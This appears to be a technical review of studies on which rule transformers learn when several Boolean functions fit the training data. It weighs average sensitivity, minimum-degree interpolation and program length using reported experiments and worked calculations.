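Peters and colleagues then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that depend on five to seven bits of a 10-bit string. Each network had 5,000 training strings, and flip rates ranged from 0 to 30 per cent. The best predictor was never more sensitive than the target function, and the two were usually identical at flip rates below about 10 per cent.

The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, with little overfitting. But they learned the target function only when it was close to the best predictor in both sensitivity and error. They did worse on clean strings as the difference in sensitivity between the two functions grew.

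This correlation does not establish that sensitivity was the cause. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in error tends to grow with the difference in sensitivity. A network that only minimised its error on noisy strings would fail on the same functions, regardless of its other preferences.

### The trap function

To isolate sensitivity, Peters and colleagues looked for a target function whose best predictor is much less sensitive than the target itself but hardly more accurate. They searched functions of four to eight bits that depend only on the number of ones, at flip rates from 20 to 30 per cent. They chose a flip rate of 20 per cent and a function that depends on eight bits of a 14-bit string and outputs 1 when exactly three or four of those eight are ones.

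The best predictor differs from it only on strings with two ones among the eight bits. When the network receives such a string, the probability that the original had three or four ones is 51.8 per cent, so 1 is the slightly better answer. The other values in the table follow from the definition.

| | Target function | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 1 when the number of ones is | 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
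| Average sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.625 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 6 | 7 |
| Inputs with sensitivity 0, out of 256 | 46 | 94 |
| Share of squared Fourier weight on 8-bit parity | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| Accuracy on noisy strings | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy on clean strings | 100% | 89.1% |

Peters and colleagues trained 19 networks of each kind on 10,000 noisy strings. The transformers moved towards the less sensitive predictor, although some ended considerably closer to the target function than others. The LSTMs memorised the training strings and learned neither rule. On noisy strings, the networks' accuracies were mostly between about 50 and 60 per cent. Each rule scores about 62 per cent, so most of the transformers probably learned neither exactly.

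The two rules are also only approximately tied. A network that minimised its error would move towards the best predictor from noisy strings even without a preference for low sensitivity, but that predictor's advantage is very small. A random set of 10,000 training strings contains about 1,100 with two ones among the relevant bits. Among these, label 1 appears about 39 more times than label 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 33. Peters and colleagues also selected a dataset on which the two rules were especially close.

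The trap is useful because sensitivity and degree favour different rules. The target function and the best predictor both have degree 8, but the target function has much less weight on the 8-bit parity. A minimum-degree preference would therefore favour the target function, although that account was developed for functions that fit the training data exactly. The transformers moved towards the best predictor, as average sensitivity predicts. Label balance could also explain this result, since the best predictor outputs 1 on 60 per cent of clean strings and the target function on 49 per cent.

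### Rewarding sensitivity during training

Peters and colleagues then added a term to the training loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. The term is −λ times the network's average sensitivity, where λ sets its strength. The term lowers the loss more for more sensitive networks, so it rewards sensitivity. The paper's abstract wrongly describes it as "penalizing high-sensitivity solutions", but the main text correctly describes a penalty on low sensitivity.

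With λ = 1, most of the transformers ended much closer to the target function, and Peters and colleagues report that the transformers could learn it. This worked only for a narrow range of λ. The term has little effect when λ is too small, and when λ is too large it presumably pushes the network past the target function towards even more sensitive ones, such as the 8-bit parity.

The result shows that transformers can learn the target function from this training data, so their failure without the extra term was not due to a lack of capacity. It is weaker evidence about why they failed, because when two rules are nearly tied, a reward for sensitivity can lead the model to learn the more sensitive one whether the other rule's original advantage came from low sensitivity, label balance or slightly better accuracy.

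The extra reward term did not help when the difference in accuracy was larger. Peters and colleagues tested the majority of four bits in 30-bit strings, counting ties as 1 and flipping each input bit with 32 per cent probability. The best predictor for this task answers 1 unless all four bits are 0. It has an average sensitivity of 0.5 and is right on 70.2 per cent of noisy strings, while the target function has an average sensitivity of 1.5 and is right on 68.0 per cent. Always answering 1 is right on 68.8 per cent, slightly more than the target function. No network came close to learning the target function, with or without the reward.

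A stronger test would use a target function whose best predictor is *more* sensitive than the function itself. The more accurate of the two rules would then be the more sensitive one. Such functions are rare, but Peters and colleagues give an example, a weighted vote of six bits with 40 per cent flips. Such a high flip rate would leave little signal to learn from, so the experiment would probably need a lot of data.

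### Counting brackets or matching them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on strings of opening and closing brackets. With only two symbols, every rule for strings of a given length is a Boolean function. The study was about predicting a network's behaviour from its attention patterns, but the two rules that fit the training data differ greatly in sensitivity.

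EQUAL-COUNT accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. NESTED also requires that no closing bracket comes before its partner, so it accepts "(())" and rejects "())(". Half of the million training strings satisfy both rules and the other half satisfy neither. The test strings satisfy EQUAL-COUNT but not NESTED.

Under either rule, flipping any bracket of an accepted string makes the counts unequal, so the rule rejects the new string. A rule's average sensitivity on strings of length n is therefore 2n times the share of strings it accepts. At length 20, the average length in the data, EQUAL-COUNT accepts 17.6 per cent of all strings and NESTED 1.6 per cent, which gives average sensitivities of 7.0 and 0.64. NESTED is also no more sensitive than EQUAL-COUNT at any individual string, so a preference for low sensitivity predicts that transformers will favour NESTED, whichever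 strings go into the average.

Li and colleagues trained 270 networks with one to three layers, and all of them reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on held-out strings like those in training. No one-layer network learned NESTED. Networks with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on the random seed and other settings. Weight decay made two-layer networks more likely to learn NESTED and three-layer networks more likely to learn EQUAL-COUNT.

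One-layer networks probably failed because of how they are built. Comparing two totals takes one average over the string, which a single attention head can compute. Checking the nesting takes a running count at every position and then a check that no count is negative. The limits of a single layer do not explain why many deeper networks also learned the much more sensitive rule.

Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay applied a third rule to the test strings, accepting a string if it began with an opening bracket. That rule mislabels half of the unacceptable training strings, so the networks cannot have relied on it during training. Li and colleagues suggest that it remained from an early stage of training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A network's behaviour where two rules disagree may therefore come from a third rule that does not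 fit the training data.

Indirect evidence can also overturn an initial preference. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) withheld one entry of 3-bit parity and found that transformers gave the less sensitive answer for that entry until they predicted the visible entries well.

### Choosing a rule from examples in a prompt

A language model can also choose between two rules from labelled examples in its prompt, without further training. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4 in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. The examples were strings of five to seven bits whose labels fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three particular bits". The two rules disagreed on the final string.

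Across 50 prompts, GPT-4's answers matched the copying rule. That rule has average sensitivity 1, compared with 1.5 for 3-bit majority, so the result is consistent with a preference for low sensitivity. But copying also has lower degree (1 rather than 3), uses fewer bits and is easier to describe.

As a control, Deora and colleagues used examples with majority labels on which the copying rule was always wrong. GPT-4's answers then agreed with majority more often. But there are only two labels, so the correct label for every example, and for the final string, was the reverse of the first bit. GPT-4 could have answered correctly by reversing the first bit, a rule that also has sensitivity 1. The control therefore does not show that GPT-4 could infer the majority rule from a prompt.

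Deora and colleagues also trained transformers on random sequences in which the next symbol depends on either the previous symbol or the previous three. When a prompt came from the simpler kind of sequence, networks trained on both kinds used statistics based on only the previous symbol, even though the three-symbol rule also fits such a prompt. Networks trained only on the three-symbol kind did not switch to the simpler rule. In this setting, the architecture alone did not produce the preference for the simpler rule, which depended on training with both kinds of sequence.

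Their explanation is Bayesian. A family of rules with more free parameters spreads its probability over more possibilities, so it gives less probability to a prompt that a simpler family fits equally well. With three symbols, the one-symbol family has 6 free parameters and the three-symbol family has 54. The penalty grows with the number of parameters and the logarithm of the prompt's length, and does not involve sensitivity.

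## Withheld inputs: sensitivity against polynomial degree

In both the GPT-4 experiment and the frozen-bit example, the copying rule has lower sensitivity and lower degree than its competitor, so we cannot tell from a label which of the two properties explains the preference. A network trained to output a real number gives more information. Abbe and colleagues used real-valued outputs in their experiments, first in 2023 and then in the extended version of 2024.

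### Withholding a combination of bits

Abbe and colleagues remove from training every string in which a few relevant bits take a chosen combination of values, and leave the other bits random. In one task the target is the product x₁x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are never both −1 in training. The network trains on all the remaining strings, or a large sample of them, until it fits them almost perfectly. Its outputs on the withheld strings then depend on its inductive bias.

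The function the network has learned is identified from its Fourier coefficients. The coefficient of a parity is the average, over all strings including the withheld ones, of the network's output multiplied by that parity.

At least one of the two bits is 1 in every training string, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0. Multiplying this out gives x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. The linear function on the right therefore fits the training data as well as the product does, and so does any weighted average of the two.

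Among functions that fit the training data, the minimum-degree interpolator is the one with the lowest degree profile. A function's degree profile lists its squared Fourier weight on parities of size n, then of size n − 1, and so on down to the constant. The lower of two profiles is the one with the smaller value at the first entry where they differ. For 3-bit majority, the profile is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0).

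The minimum-degree interpolator must meet a stricter criterion than lowest degree alone. Suppose the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ and x₁ is always 1 in training. Both x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₂ + x₃x₄ fit the data and have degree 2, but only the second is the minimum-degree interpolator, because it also replaces x₁x₂ with x₂.

There is always exactly one minimum-degree interpolator. If two different fits had the same profile, their average would also fit and would have a lower profile. This argument requires that fits can take any real value, because averaging outputs of +1 and −1 gives 0. The interpolator can therefore output values that are not labels, as in the task above, where x₁ + x₂ − 1 equals −3 on the withheld strings.

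### What is proved for simpler models

The main theorem covers the random features model, a two-layer network that trains only its output weights and leaves the first layer at its random starting weights. In a random feature, each k-bit parity has a squared coefficient of about 1/dᵏ, where d is the length of the string. Giving a k-bit parity the coefficient c in the network's output therefore requires output weights with a squared norm of about c²dᵏ. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the fit whose output weights have the smallest norm, so it avoids parities over many bits wherever parities over fewer bits can replace them.

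In the frozen-bit example, if the model puts a share α of the output on the parity x₁x₂ and the rest on x₂, the penalty is (1 − α)²d + α²d², ignoring constant factors. This is smallest at α = 1/(1 + d). At d = 15 the model would still put about 6 per cent on the parity, and this share goes to zero as the strings get longer. Abbe and colleagues call such a remainder leakage.

Average sensitivity is also a sum of squared coefficients with a weight for each parity, but the weight of a k-bit parity is k instead of dᵏ, so it rises less steeply with size. A two-bit parity has only twice the weight of a single bit, and the least sensitive real-valued fit therefore has α = 1/3.

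The theorem assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed while the string length and the number of features grow. Its result also depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each feature applies to its weighted sum. With ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with 0, a 3-bit parity is as hard to fit as a 4-bit one. Abbe and colleagues trained a ReLU model on x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄x₅x₆ with x₁ frozen at 1. The trained model had x₂x₃ in place of x₁x₂x₃, but gave equal coefficients to x₄x₅x₆ and x₁x₄x₅x₆.

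Two further theorems cover linear networks, which can compute only weighted sums of the bits. When one bit is always 1 in training, the network can account for its contribution through either the bit's weight or a constant. If the starting weights are very small, gradient descent adjusts the final constant much faster than anything else, so the frozen bit ends up with almost no weight. Abbe and colleagues prove this for simplified "diagonal" networks with two or more layers and for fully connected networks with two layers, and they conjecture it for deeper fully connected networks. Linear networks cannot compute the parity x₁x₂, so these theorems do not address the choice between copying and parity.

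None of the proofs covers transformers. Lintilhac and Shaikh point out that the evidence for the hypothesis consists of experiments and of results for much simpler architectures.

### Coefficients measured in transformers

Abbe and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer to minimise squared error on 15-bit strings, and averaged the coefficients over ten runs per task.

| Target | Withheld strings | Minimum-degree interpolator |
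|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | x₁ = x₂ = −1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁ | x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂ |
| Sum of the products of three neighbouring bits on a circle of 15 | x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −1 | Replaces x₁x₂x₃ with x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁ − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 1 |

In all three tasks the transformer learned a function very close to the minimum-degree interpolator, with coefficients close to zero on the products that lower-degree ones could replace. The first task gave a similar result with 32,768 random 40-bit training strings. The third target depends on every bit, so the effect is not limited to targets with few relevant bits.

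The transformer's error in the third task is also close to that of the minimum-degree interpolator. The interpolator outputs 8 more than the target on one string in eight and agrees with it elsewhere, so its mean squared error over all strings is 64/8 = 8. Abbe and colleagues report 8.14 for the transformer. When they added a training penalty for outputs that change when the bits of a string are shuffled, the error fell to 0.95 and the coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ mostly recovered. The transformer could therefore represent the symmetric target, but training without the penalty led it to the asymmetric alternative.

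Abbe and colleagues also apply the idea to training on short inputs. If a network learns k-bit parity only from strings with at most r entries of −1, exactly one function of degree r or less fits the data, and its squared error exceeds the square of "k − 1 choose r". For 15 bits and r = 6, that function's constant term alone has size 3,003, whereas the target is always +1 or −1. By an independent calculation, the fitted function's average sensitivity is above 24 million, compared with 15 for the parity. The lowest-degree fit can therefore be far more sensitive than the target. They ran this experiment with a feed-forward network. As they lowered r, the network put less weight on the full parity and more on parities of fewer bits, but a preference for low sensitivity would also predict less weight on the full parity.

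### The two-bit product worked out

The next two calculations are also independent and do not come from the paper. They use the real-valued version of average sensitivity.

Take the target x₁x₂ with x₁ = x₂ = −1 withheld, and suppose that the learned function depends only on these two bits. Training fixes three of its four values. If t is the fourth, the coefficients are

- (t − 1)/4 for the constant,
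- (1 − t)/4 for each single bit,
- (3 + t)/4 for x₁x₂.

The average sensitivity is 2 × ((1 − t)/4)² + 2 × ((3 + t)/4)², which simplifies to 1 + (t + 1)²/4.

| Fit | t | Coefficient of x₁x₂ | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (parity) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Least sensitive | −1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Minimum degree | −3 | 0 | 2 |

The minimum-degree interpolator is exactly as sensitive as the parity. It adds the effects of the two bits, so each −1 lowers the output by 2, and two of them lower it from 1 to −3. The least sensitive fit gives the withheld strings the same output as both neighbouring combinations.

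Since the coefficient measured by Abbe and colleagues is close to 0, their transformer's output on the withheld strings must be close to −3. A preference for low average sensitivity would have produced an output of −1 on those strings, and all of the function's outputs would then have been proper labels. So degree, not sensitivity, predicts the learned function in this experiment.

The difference disappears if the output is rounded to a label, because −1 and −3 both round to −1, giving a function that is 1 only when both bits are 1. It also disappears if the choice is restricted to functions with outputs +1 and −1, because t = −1 then has both the lower sensitivity and the smaller coefficient on x₁x₂.

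### Three-bit majority

Majority of three bits, again with x₁ = x₂ = −1 withheld, leaves two values open, one for each value of x₃. Call them u when x₃ is 1 and v when x₃ is −1. Adding up the squared changes between neighbouring inputs gives an average sensitivity of

1 + (2(u − 1)² + 2(v + 1)² + (u − v)²)/16.

The minimum is at u = 1/2 and v = −1/2. The minimum-degree interpolator is (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2, which has no 3-bit term.

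| Fit | u | v | Coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | −1 | −1 | −1/2 | 1.5 |
| Minimum degree | 1 | −3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Least sensitive | 1/2 | −1/2 | −3/8 | 1.125 |
| Either of the last two, rounded | 1 | −1 | −1/4 | 1.25 |

In this task, the minimum-degree interpolator is more sensitive than the target. Abbe and colleagues ran the task on 40-bit strings and found that the transformer learned the minimum-degree interpolator with a small leakage, so with real-valued outputs it again favoured low degree over low sensitivity.

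Both simplicity measures again give the same labels after rounding. The rounded function equals x₃ on the two withheld strings, while majority is −1 on both. Of the four ways to label these strings, copying x₃ gives the lowest average sensitivity and the least weight on the 3-bit parity. A study that recorded only labels could have reported either task as support for low sensitivity.

### A weaker preference in smaller transformers

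*Making Transformers Logical*, published in August 2026, repeats these tasks with a four-layer transformer. On the two-bit product, it reports an error of 1.41, with 100% accuracy on the training combinations and 0% on the withheld one. The paper describes this as convergence to the minimum-degree interpolator, but the size of the error does not fit that description.

If the test strings cover all combinations equally, the error on this task is (1 − t)²/4. The minimum-degree interpolator would have an error of 4, and the least sensitive fit would have an error of 1. An error of 1.41 means that t is about −1.4 and the coefficient on x₁x₂ is about 0.41. The table compares the unmodified transformer's measured errors on all four tasks with the errors predicted for these two fits. The last row uses only withheld strings, and the predictions are independent calculations.

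| Task | Measured error | Minimum degree | Least sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit product | 1.41 ± 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 3-bit majority | 0.35 ± 0.22 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Products on a circle | 4.00 ± 2.48 | 8 | 1.60 |
| Weighted sum of three products | 14.98 ± 0.26 | 19.25 | 8.56 |

The first two results are much closer to the least sensitive fit, and the last is closer to the minimum-degree interpolator. The circle task is hard to interpret because the runs varied widely and the network made errors on about 6 per cent of the strings from the training combinations.

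The average for majority probably combines two different outcomes. Accuracy on withheld strings was 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points over five runs, which is almost exactly what one run at 100 per cent and four at 50 would produce. If the successful run had an error near zero, the other four had an average error of about 0.43, still far below the 1 that minimum degree predicts.

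These numbers do not establish that the smaller transformer preferred low sensitivity, because a leaky preference for low degree would also give a result between the parity and the linear fit. They do show that not every transformer produces the near-zero coefficients seen in the earlier experiments. The smaller transformer had a third as many layers and half as many heads as the earlier one. Its learning rate, the size of each training step, started at 10⁻³, a hundred times the 10⁻⁵ that *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) gives for the earlier transformer.

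Limited capacity does not explain the result, because the same network labelled all the withheld strings correctly once its attention mask contained the right pattern. Masks with the same number of trainable parameters but no task information left the error at about 1.4.

### Conditions that weaken the preference for low degree

Abbe and colleagues found that larger learning rates increase leakage, but they demonstrated this only for a feed-forward network. On the two-bit product, that network's leakage stayed below one half at every learning rate that kept training stable. Given the results above, the same effect is plausible in transformers, but this is an extrapolation.

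Irrelevant bits also affect which rule the transformer learns. In another task, the target is a 4-bit parity whose first bit is always 1 in training, so the parity of the other three bits also fits the training data. On strings of exactly four bits, the transformer almost recovered the 4-bit parity. When the researchers added a few irrelevant bits, the coefficient of the 4-bit parity dropped rapidly and the transformer learned the 3-bit parity. The 4-bit parity has higher degree and higher average sensitivity than the 3-bit parity, so neither a preference for low degree nor one for low sensitivity explains the result on short strings. On the two-bit product, the transformer still preferred low degree even on short strings.

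The most direct evidence on the frozen-bit example comes from their tests of causal attention, in which no position can attend to later ones. The strings have 16 bits, the target is the parity of two of them, and one of those two is always 1 in training. The table gives the learned coefficient of the parity, averaged over ten runs, and the remainder is the coefficient of the bit that varies.

| Relevant bits | Frozen bit | Causal, no position vectors | Causal, with position vectors |
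|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 and 9 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 15 and 16 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 15 and 16 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Three other placements gave coefficients of 0.02 or less. With ordinary two-way attention and position vectors, the coefficient was negligible wherever the bits were.

The first row is the frozen-bit example. When bit 1 is −1, the output is (1 − 2α) times bit 2, where α is the coefficient of the parity. Rounding this output gives the copying rule if α is below one half and the parity if α is above it. The causal transformer without position vectors had α slightly above one half, so rounding would give the parity, while every other network in these tests would copy.

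Average sensitivity and degree are the same in every placement of a given pair of rules, but the learned coefficient ranges from about 0 to 0.55, so something about position must account for the difference. Abbe and colleagues do not settle on an explanation, and argue that two-way attention is the more natural choice for inputs with no inherent order.

The near-zero coefficients in this table are weaker evidence against a preference for low sensitivity than those for the two-bit product. The least sensitive real-valued fit would have α = 1/3, but the least sensitive fit that outputs only +1 or −1 has α = 0. A network that preferred low sensitivity and also tended to output +1 or −1 would therefore copy exactly, which gives α = 0.

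### The AND of all bits

Zhou and colleagues found a task on which the minimum-degree account gives the wrong labels. The target is the AND of 20 bits, each written as 0 or 1. Half of the training examples are the string of 20 ones, with label 1. Each of the other examples has a single 0, among the first 15 bits, and label 0. The last five bits are always 1 in training. In the test strings, 0s appear only among those last five bits.

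A standard transformer with causal attention labelled the test strings with 100 per cent accuracy. It had learned that a 0 in any position makes the answer 0, including positions that never contained a 0 in training.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the minimum-degree interpolator ignores every bit that never varies in training. If a fitting function depends on such a bit, replacing the bit with its constant value leaves the training outputs unchanged and lowers the degree profile. An independent calculation gives the interpolator explicitly as the sum of the first 15 bits minus 14, which is 1 when all 15 are ones and 0 when exactly one is 0. After rounding, it is the AND of the first 15 bits, so it outputs 1 on every test string and gets half of them wrong.

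Sensitivity identifies the right rule, at least when averaged over all strings. An AND of k bits has average sensitivity 2k/2ᵏ, regardless of string length.

| | AND of all 20 bits | AND of the first 15 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity over all strings | 0.000038 | 0.00092 |
| Normalised sensitivity | 0.0000019 | 0.000046 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 20 | 15 |
| Average sensitivity over the training examples | 10.5 | 8 |

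No fitting function with two labels has a lower average sensitivity than the AND of all 20 bits. Its label changes across only 20 pairs of neighbouring strings, the minimum for any non-constant function on 20 bits. But both values in the first row are nearly zero, and such a small difference seems unlikely to steer training. The two rules differed by 0.875 in the trap experiment, where transformers also moved towards the less sensitive function.

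Averaging sensitivity over the training examples also reverses the ranking, because half of them are the all-ones string, where each AND has its maximum sensitivity. Low sensitivity therefore predicts the learned rule only if the average includes about a million strings outside the training set.

### Program length as an explanation

Zhou and colleagues explain the result using RASP-L, their small programming language for transformers. A RASP-L program takes a sequence and returns one of the same length. It can apply an operation to each element separately, or imitate an attention head by selecting earlier positions that pass a comparison and taking the mean, minimum or maximum of their values. Its numbers are small integers. It can compare positions or move them by one step, but it cannot do general arithmetic on them.

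Zhou and colleagues' working hypothesis is that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. The AND of all the bits takes a single line, which searches the preceding sequence for a 0 and returns 1 if it finds none. To compute the AND of only the first 15 bits, a program must also exclude the last five positions. This makes the program longer without improving the fit, so on this account the transformer includes the last five bits. They add that the result does not hold for ordinary feed-forward networks, which have no attention head to perform the search.

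This explanation predicts the labels correctly without using the near-zero sensitivities. However, finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable, so the hypothesis is often hard to apply before the experiment. Program length is also only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a transformer, since one layer can sometimes compute what takes a program several lines.

Abbe and colleagues reply that the AND task is a boundary case, because every bit of the string is relevant to the target. The minimum-degree account also did not hold for their 4-bit parity task when the string had no irrelevant bits, but it did when they added some. Zhou and colleagues say the results are consistent, since neither account is supposed to apply everywhere. The training data also differ greatly, as the AND task has only 16 distinct training strings, all almost entirely ones. It also uses causal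 attention, and its outputs are labels instead of real values. A fair test of the reply would add random irrelevant bits to the AND task. The one-line program would then fail, because a 0 among the irrelevant bits would change its output, and any correct program would have to select positions.

### Inputs with three values

Pushkin and colleagues tested whether the preference for low degree holds when inputs are not binary. Each input could be −1, 0 or 1, and the target was again x₁x₂. At least one of x₁ and x₂ was 1 in every training example, so the linear function x₁ + x₂ − 1 still fits the training data, as it does with binary inputs.

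At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the transformer's coefficients settled near those of

(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)/2,

which has degree 4. Checking all nine combinations shows that this polynomial is simply the smaller of x₁ and x₂. At x₁ = x₂ = −1 it gives −1, the value that the least sensitive fit has in the binary version of the task. The minimum-degree interpolator gives −3 there.

The minimum also fits the program-length account, because taking a minimum over selected positions is one of the basic operations in RASP-L. The AND of a set of bits is their minimum, since the minimum is 1 only if every bit is 1. The paper does not make this connection, and a program for the task would still have to select the two relevant positions.

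With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, but x₁x₂ seemed likely to end up with the largest. On binary inputs, the same target and learning rate had led to the linear function. Pushkin and colleagues also note that the binary experiments stopped once the error was low enough, while theirs continued until the coefficients were stable. Longer training might therefore weaken the preference for low degree on binary inputs as well.

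In a simpler test with five input values, the target was always 1, and x₁ was fixed at 1 during training. The transformer learned the constant and ignored x₁, as the minimum-degree account predicts. Some random features models failed the same test. With the activation (1 + x)², the model converges in theory to (2/5)x₁ + 3/5, although the constant function has lower degree. Pushkin and colleagues prove that the minimum-degree result holds for random features if the input values are evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. With two values, those points are +1 and −1, so binary inputs are a special case where the minimum-degree account works unusually well.

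## Cases in which sensitivity does not pick out the learned rule

On the AND task, low sensitivity predicted the learned rule and low degree did not. For other pairs of rules, sensitivity probably predicts the wrong rule, predicts neither, or gives a prediction that depends on which inputs it is averaged over. On images and text, it is hard even to tell which of two rules is less sensitive.

### Majority against a 3-bit parity

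Two rules for 41-bit strings are the majority of all 41 bits and the parity of the first three bits, which is 1 when they contain an odd number of ones. Suppose a training set contains only strings on which these rules agree. The parity has lower average sensitivity (3 against 5.14) and lower degree (3 against 41), so both measures favour it. The following independent calculation suggests that gradient training would find majority instead, but no published experiment with a transformer appears to have tested this prediction.

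Write bits and labels as +1 and −1, and call the two rules M (majority) and P (parity).

1. Over all strings, the average of M × xᵢ is 0.1254 for every bit i. This is majority's Fourier coefficient on a single bit. The average of P × xᵢ is 0 for every bit, because a single bit of a 3-bit parity carries no information about it.
2. The average of M × P is −0.0032, so the rules agree on (1 − 0.0032)/2 of all strings, or 49.8 per cent.
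3. The quantity (M + P)/2 equals the label where the rules agree and 0 where they disagree. Its average product with xᵢ over all strings is 0.0627. Dividing by 0.498 gives the correlation between bit i and the label on the training strings, which is 0.126.

Every bit, including the first three, therefore matches the label on about 56 per cent of the training strings, and this correlation comes entirely from majority. By the same calculation, every product of two bits has a correlation of 0 with the label. The parity contributes a correlation only through the product of its own three bits, which is one of 10,660 possible triples.

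Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of the bits, with all weights starting at zero. Given enough data, one gradient step gives all 41 bits the same weight. The sign of the sum is then the majority, so the model labels every training string correctly and no errors remain to push it towards the parity. A transformer can compute the same sum with one attention head that spreads its attention evenly.

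Some pressure to use the parity remains, because the usual training loss also penalises low confidence. In about 24 per cent of strings the majority wins by a single vote, so the sum is small. Using the parity would raise the network's confidence on those strings, but so would larger weights on the votes. Weight decay penalises large weights, so very long training with weight decay might give a different result.

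Transformers learned every 3-bit function in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments and learned majority in Kövér and colleagues' experiments, so an inability to learn the other rule would not explain a preference for majority here.

### Experiments with an easier and a harder rule

The closest experiments pair an easier Boolean rule with a harder one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained networks on strings in which the two rules depend on separate bits. One rule always gives the label, and the other matches the label on a fraction λ of the strings, so both rules fit perfectly at λ = 1. They prove that the label's correlation with any parity is the first rule's Fourier coefficient plus (2λ − 1) times the second's. At λ = 1 both coefficients have full weight, as in the calculation above, except that the calculation includes a small correction because its two rules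 share bits.

In their main parity experiment, the label was a 10-bit parity, and a 4-bit parity matched it on 90 per cent of strings (λ = 0.9). The network first followed the 4-bit parity almost completely and learned the 10-bit parity later. To explain the delay, they assume that one part of the network already gives the best answer the easier rule allows, while the rest still outputs almost nothing. The gradient towards the harder rule is then multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.36 at λ = 0.9 and about 0.04 at λ = 0.99. With an unlimited supply of fresh strings, networks still learned the harder rule at λ = 0.99. At λ = 1 the factor is zero, so under these assumptions the network keeps whichever rule it learns first.

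This supports the mechanism behind the majority prediction, but all the Boolean experiments used feed-forward networks, most of them with two layers and 100 units. The pairs also do not separate the effect of sensitivity from that of ease of search, because a 4-bit parity is less sensitive than a 10-bit one, has lower degree and is easier to find.

A different pairing of functions from the same paper would separate sensitivity from ease of search. Besides parities, Qiu and colleagues used "staircase" functions, which add up x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on for d terms and output the sign of the total. By an independent calculation, a staircase with an odd number of terms has an average sensitivity of exactly (d + 1)/2. A 7-term staircase therefore has sensitivity 4, the same as a 4-bit parity, and a 9-term staircase has sensitivity 5. Staircases are still much easier to learn, with difficulty growing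 polynomially in the number of terms, whereas for parities it grows exponentially in the number of bits. This is because a network can begin learning a staircase from simple partial predictors. In the 7-term staircase, for example, the first bit alone matches the label on 66 per cent of strings. If a 9-term staircase competed with a 4-bit parity, the parity would have lower sensitivity but the staircase would be easier to find. Qiu and colleagues paired staircases only with staircases and parities only with parities.

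*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested transformers, but not on a choice between rules. Its simplest experiment used a four-layer feed-forward network with 32 input bits and two outputs. One output had to copy a single bit and the other the parity of four other bits. The network learned the copy almost at once and the parity much later. Even after it had learned both perfectly, the copied bit accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer than the parity did. Training on the parity first narrowed this gap but did not close it. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), also concludes that the order of learning explains only part of the difference.

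The transformers in the same study read strings of letters and reported several features of each string, such as whether a group of letters matched a target exactly, or whether the number of matches was odd. Near the output, simpler features again accounted for more of the variation in the network's representations. But the features were statistically independent and the network had to report each one separately, so it had to learn all of them. The experiment therefore shows which features a transformer represents most strongly, but not which one it would use if more than one could produce the label.

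*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) provides less direct evidence. Small transformers learned sparse parity, where the relevant positions are fixed, and they learned to look up a bit at a position specified by the input. They could not learn to combine the two by computing the parity of two or three bits at positions specified by the input. In all three tasks, only a few of the data bits matter for any given input, so a low count of relevant bits did not guarantee success.

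The other case is Gray's experiment, which withheld an entry of 3-bit parity. Filling in the parity answer gives a function with an average sensitivity of 3, while the opposite answer gives 2.25. The transformer still recovered the parity answer with an accuracy of up to 100 per cent. But the visible data provided indirect evidence for that answer, so the two completions did not fit the data equally well.

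### Replacing the average with the profile

A defender of sensitivity can argue that the average is the wrong summary of it. Kövér and colleagues write that the bias appears "more fundamentally" in the distribution of sensitivities, and they count the strings with sensitivity zero. No string has sensitivity zero under the 3-bit parity, whereas 76 per cent of all 41-bit strings do under majority. By this count majority is the simpler rule, as it was in the comparison with FIRST, and the predictions from sensitivity and gradients now agree.

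However, the count of strings with sensitivity zero is a worse predictor of the learned rule in the frozen-bit example. The copying rule and the 2-bit parity tie because neither has any such strings. The AND of the two bits has sensitivity zero on a quarter of all strings, so by this count transformers should prefer it to both, but they generally learned the copying rule.

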